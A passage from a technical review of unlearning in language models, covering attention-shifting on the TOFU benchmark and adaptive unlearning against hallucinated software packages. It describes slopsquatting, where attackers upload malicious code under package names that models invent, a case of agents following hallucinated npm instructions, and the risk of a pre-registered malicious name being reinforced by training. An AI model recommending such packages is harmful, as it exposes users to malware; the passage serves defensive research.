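Here a is the original attention to the word, λ sets the strength of the reduction, and dividing by the total makes the head's attention add up to 1 again. If a head gives a key word 60% of its attention and λ is 0.9, the new share is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40), or 13%. The researchers train small added modules, with about 12 million weights, to match these targets. On retained text, they train the modules to give important words slightly more attention.

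The method was tested on a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights that had learned about TOFU's invented authors. After being made to forget five of these authors, the model neither repeated nor invented facts about them when asked the original questions. When the questions were reworded or distorted, it invented answers 5 to 7% of the time. Its accuracy on the other invented authors rose from 0.70 to 0.76, while its accuracy on real authors and general knowledge fell from 0.83 to 0.80.

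A model that invents nothing may still fail to refuse honestly. Asked where the fictional author Evelyn Desmet was born, the model replied, "Nobody knows." This avoids giving a false birthplace, but it claims that no one has the information when only the model lacks it. Another answer, about an author's birth, began normally and then became garbled. Garbled text counts as neither repetition nor invention, so the zero rates do not show how often a user would get a clear refusal.

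The method also worked less well on web text containing code and addresses, where the words that carry a fact are harder to identify. Tan and colleagues describe the method as suppressing behaviour, since traces of the knowledge may remain and further training on the forgotten material could restore it.

A frequent competing fact might cause more trouble than these tests suggest, because TOFU contains no dominant fact that the model could give instead when a key word loses attention. If a developer used the method to remove Maren's link to the play, reducing attention to "stage" could make the model more likely to answer "Verl", since Huang and colleagues found that overshadowing was worse when attention to the distinguishing word was low. No one appears to have tested attention shifting on a pair of facts like this.

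### Honest refusal and the retrained model

TOFU measures forgetting by how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained model. A refusal can therefore lower a method's score, because the retrained model may guess where the unlearned one refuses. Attention shifting scored only 0.17 on this measure, while ULD, which subtracts the predictions of a small model trained on the forget set, scored 0.89. But when asked where Desmet was born, the model unlearned with ULD answered "London, England", when the correct answer was Brussels. A developer who wants to remove every sign of the original training data might prefer ULD's result, but for someone who relies on the model for facts, the invented birthplace is worse than no answer.

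## Removing invented software packages by unlearning

Unlearning can cause invented answers, but researchers have also used it to remove them. A good test case is package hallucination, in which a model writing code names a software package that does not exist.

Programmers download packages of ready-made code from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The command "pip install" followed by a name fetches whatever PyPI holds under that name, and anyone can upload a package. This allows an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, in which the attacker asks a model for code, notes which package names it invents, and uploads malicious code under those names.

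Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes a case from January 2026. A model had invented the npm package "react-codeshift" in instructions for AI agents, and people had copied the instructions into 237 code repositories. Eriksen registered the name with a harmless package, which then got a few downloads a day, apparently from agents following the instructions.

### How often models invent packages

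Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Their rates of invented packages ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.80%, so it no longer lagged behind the commercial models. However, the best rate was no lower than the best rate in 2024.

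Smaller models invent packages more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 12.6% for Python and 44.8% for Rust with the 6.7-billion-weight DeepSeek-Coder. The rate also depends on the prompt. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found rates of 0–10% on routine tasks and 40–73% on prompts designed to elicit invented names.

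Attackers can exploit these errors because models repeat them. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues found in *Package Hallucinations* (2025) that about 45% of invented names came back every time they repeated the prompt. In Churilov's study, all five models invented 104 names in common. About 1% of all the names those models invented were registered as real packages within six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

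### How adaptive unlearning works

Most unlearning methods start with a fixed forget set, but nobody can list every package a model might invent. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, therefore built the forget set from the model's own answers during training. Their method, adaptive unlearning, repeats this cycle:

1. The current model writes code for each prompt several times and lists the packages that the code needs.
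2. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's index and labels it real or invented.
3. The model trains on the labelled answers for 20 passes.
4. If a prompt no longer produces invented names, or has been in use for five cycles, the model rewrites it in different words that call for the same packages.

The loss has a separate term for each of three kinds of token:

loss = 1.00 · L_real + 1.25 · L_invented + 1.00 · L_other

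L_real is the ordinary training loss on the names of real packages, which makes them more likely, and L_invented is the NPO loss on invented names, which makes them less likely. L_other is the ordinary loss on all other tokens, such as code and punctuation. An early version of the method left out L_other, and the model became much worse at coding.

Suppose a model lists "matplotlib", a real package for drawing graphs, and "quickplot", an invented one. Training raises the probability of "matplotlib" and lowers that of "quickplot". Because of the squeezing effect, some of the probability that "quickplot" loses could go to another invented name, such as "easyplot". If "easyplot" appears in the next cycle's answers, the program labels it as invented and training lowers its probability too. The term for real names also helps move the lost probability to real packages instead.

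Spracklen and colleagues tracked these changes for a prompt about a web framework that supports two standards, WSGI and ASGI. The model initially recommended two invented packages, "wsgi" and "asgi". During training, their probabilities fell towards zero, while those of two real packages, "uvicorn" and "wsgiref", rose from near zero to almost 1.

The method can reinforce only real package names that the model already produces. If a suitable but obscure package never appears in the sampled answers, training does not make the model more likely to suggest it.

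Both the repeated passes and the rewording reduced the share of packages named in the test that were invented. This share was 13.8% with one pass per cycle and 4.0% with 14. Without rewording, it was 10.7% in one part of the paper and 12.7% in another. It fell to 3.9% with six rewordings per prompt, but rose to 6.3% with ten.

### Effects on hallucination and coding

The researchers tested two DeepSeek-Coder models, with 7 and 16 billion weights. They compared adaptive unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO and Partial Model Collapse, which trains a model on a selection of its own answers until its range of answers narrows. The table gives the share of named packages that were invented and the average score on four coding tests.

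| Method | 7B: invented | 7B: coding | 16B: invented | 16B: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 21.2% | 67.0% | 27.8% | 77.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0% | 13.8% | 77.4% |
| NPO | 14.2% | 66.1% | 17.6% | 76.2% |
| Partial Model Collapse | 11.8% | 51.7% | 16.7% | 67.8% |
| Adaptive unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6% | 6.1% | 73.2% |

Adaptive unlearning reduced the rate by 88% in the smaller model, with no loss of coding ability. In the larger model it reduced the rate by 78%, and the model lost about four points on the coding tests. Spracklen and colleagues suggest the larger model did worse because it uses only about 2.4 billion of its weights for each token, which would scatter the training signal, but they did not test this. In their earlier work, fine-tuning on data without invented packages also cut hallucination by more than 80%, but it made the code noticeably worse.

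The starting rates are high because the researchers chose 20 prompts that made the models invent many packages. The 40 test prompts were two rewordings of each of these 20, so the results show that the improvement holds when the prompts are reworded, but not whether it extends to new programming tasks.

Some of adaptive unlearning's advantage may come from extra training. For the smaller model, it used five times the learning rate of gradient ascent and was scheduled for ten cycles of 20 passes, while gradient ascent had one cycle of ten passes.

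The same problem affects the test of the separate loss terms. The smaller model invented about 12% of package names whether the researchers removed the term for invented names or the one for real names, but both runs used the lower learning rate. The larger model, trained without the term for real names, invented 7.1%, close to the full method's 6.1%, but its coding score fell to 62.0%. That run used a higher learning rate than the full method, which may have caused some of the drop in the coding score.

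Spracklen and colleagues also measured how far each model's predictions had moved from the original's, using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. In the smaller model, the divergence was 1.42 for questions about packages and 0.08 for ordinary code. They argue from this ratio of 18 to 1 that the change was well targeted, but the three other methods had higher ratios, between 41 and 60. Adaptive unlearning also changed the model's responses to general instructions considerably, with a divergence of 0.99.

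### Fewer inventions or fewer packages?

A model can also avoid inventing packages by not naming any. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* by counting the answers that contained at least one real package. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 invented no packages when asked for installation commands, but it recommended no real ones either.

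Their own method, BOUND, uses a loss similar to adaptive unlearning's but trains only small matrices added to five parts of the network. Without the term that reinforces real packages, the share of answers naming any real package fell from 82% to 15%. *LLM Ghostbusters* does not report this share. The coding scores are a poor substitute because the tests are mostly short functions that rarely need outside packages.

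BOUND also worked much better on lists of packages than on code. On prompts not used in training, it reduced the share of invented packages by 65.4% when the model recommended packages, but by only 12.8% when the model wrote programs. Adaptive unlearning trains mainly on lists of packages, and its test counts the names a model gives when asked which packages are necessary or useful. The 88% reduction may therefore overstate the improvement in programs the model writes.

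### Why package names are an easier target

A package registry offers a quick way to check whether an answer is false, which most work on hallucination lacks. No comparable list covers every claim about who composed the music for a play. Spracklen and colleagues expect their method to work for other subjects with reliable records, such as bibliographies, but not for open-ended factual claims.

Package names are also easy to separate from the text around them. Training can lower the probability of "quickplot" without penalising the rest of the answer, whereas the error in a false explanation may span a whole sentence. Lowering a name's probability can still cause problems when the invented name shares tokens with a real one or matches a variable in someone's program.

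Taking the targets from the model's own answers avoids the damage that *Confess What You Know* found when a forget set included facts the model had never learned. The standard for success is also lower than for private information. If someone can extract a home address after unlearning, the method has failed, but a trace of "quickplot" in the weights does no harm unless the model recommends the package again.

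Checking package names against the registry can give misleading results, however. Python programs import one popular package as "cv2", but its name on PyPI is "opencv-python". Churilov's earlier versions counted some correct import names as inventions, and fixing this and other errors lowered every model's rate of invented packages by about a fifth. The registry also lists packages that programmers do not need to install, such as "wsgiref", which comes with Python.

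A more serious problem arises if an attacker registers an invented name before training begins. The program would label it as real, and adaptive unlearning would make the model recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues therefore recommend using a copy of the registry screened for malicious packages.

### Are invented names mixtures of real ones?

If package hallucinations resemble amalgamated hallucinations, the invented names should combine parts of real ones. Eriksen thinks "react-codeshift" combines two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, but nobody has traced how the model produced the name. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting When AI Agents Hallucinate Malicious Packages* describes models joining familiar word parts, such as "graph" and "orm", which need not come from two particular packages. The names "wsgi" and "asgi" have a simpler explanation, since both words were in the prompt.

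Larger counts show that invented names often resemble real ones, but not why. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) reports that 38% of the names in the 2024 study resembled real ones, and that some belonged to packages in other programming languages. Of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 54 were one edit away from a real package's name, meaning that adding, deleting or changing one character would produce it, and 81 were within two edits. But npm alone has about 4.2 million names, so many plausible inventions will resemble a real package by chance.

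Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, seem to offer stronger evidence. After they set aside real modules that models had mistaken for crates (Rust packages), 86% of the remaining errors were within five edits of a real crate's name. However, their examples include "servicebuilder" and "tokentree", which match the names of real Rust types. Correct code can put a type's name before a double colon, as it does with a crate's name, so their program probably counted some correct code as hallucination. The most frequent errors also include "thashset" and "trefcell", which look like type names with a misread tab character in front.

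Zheng and colleagues also found that 39% of the frequent invented names, again excluding modules, came from other languages or systems. This could be a form of overshadowing, if the task leads the model to name a common Python package and the word "Rust" has too little influence. To test this, researchers would need to check whether the error becomes more common as the Python package appears more often in training.

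Checking only for nonexistent packages may miss the most direct cases of overshadowing. If a model recommends a famous package when the task calls for an obscure one, its answer is wrong but the package exists. The answer would pass a registry check, and adaptive unlearning would reinforce it.

### Other ways to unlearn hallucinations

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) uses hallucinations as clues to what a model has memorised incorrectly. It compares answers with trusted evidence, traces unsupported passages to a small set of internal pathways and edits those pathways. Its scope is limited because a false answer may instead come from missing knowledge, which requires correction rather than removal.

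BOUND offers some evidence that choosing where to edit helps. When Liu and colleagues edited random parts of the network instead of those their method selected, the share of invented packages rose from 15% to 22%. Lee and colleagues found no such benefit for TOFU's fictional authors, but they chose at random among regions of the same kind, while BOUND chooses among different kinds of component.

*LLM Ghostbusters* credits Tan and colleagues with describing a trade-off in which strong unlearning damages a model's other abilities and weak unlearning lets the model fill the gap with new fabrications. In their example, a method meant to replace "physicist" with "artist" in a sentence about Einstein may produce "scientist", which reveals the fact, or "dancer", which is false. However, their study concerns removing facts a model was taught, not removing hallucinations.

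The package results do not fit this trade-off neatly. Gradient ascent, which Tan and colleagues class as aggressive, halved the rate of invented packages in the larger model and cut it by two thirds in the smaller one, with almost no change in coding scores. Partial Model Collapse left both models inventing more package names than gradient ascent did, and it did much more damage. Gradient ascent may have been safer here than in other experiments because the training was brief and targeted package names instead of whole answers.
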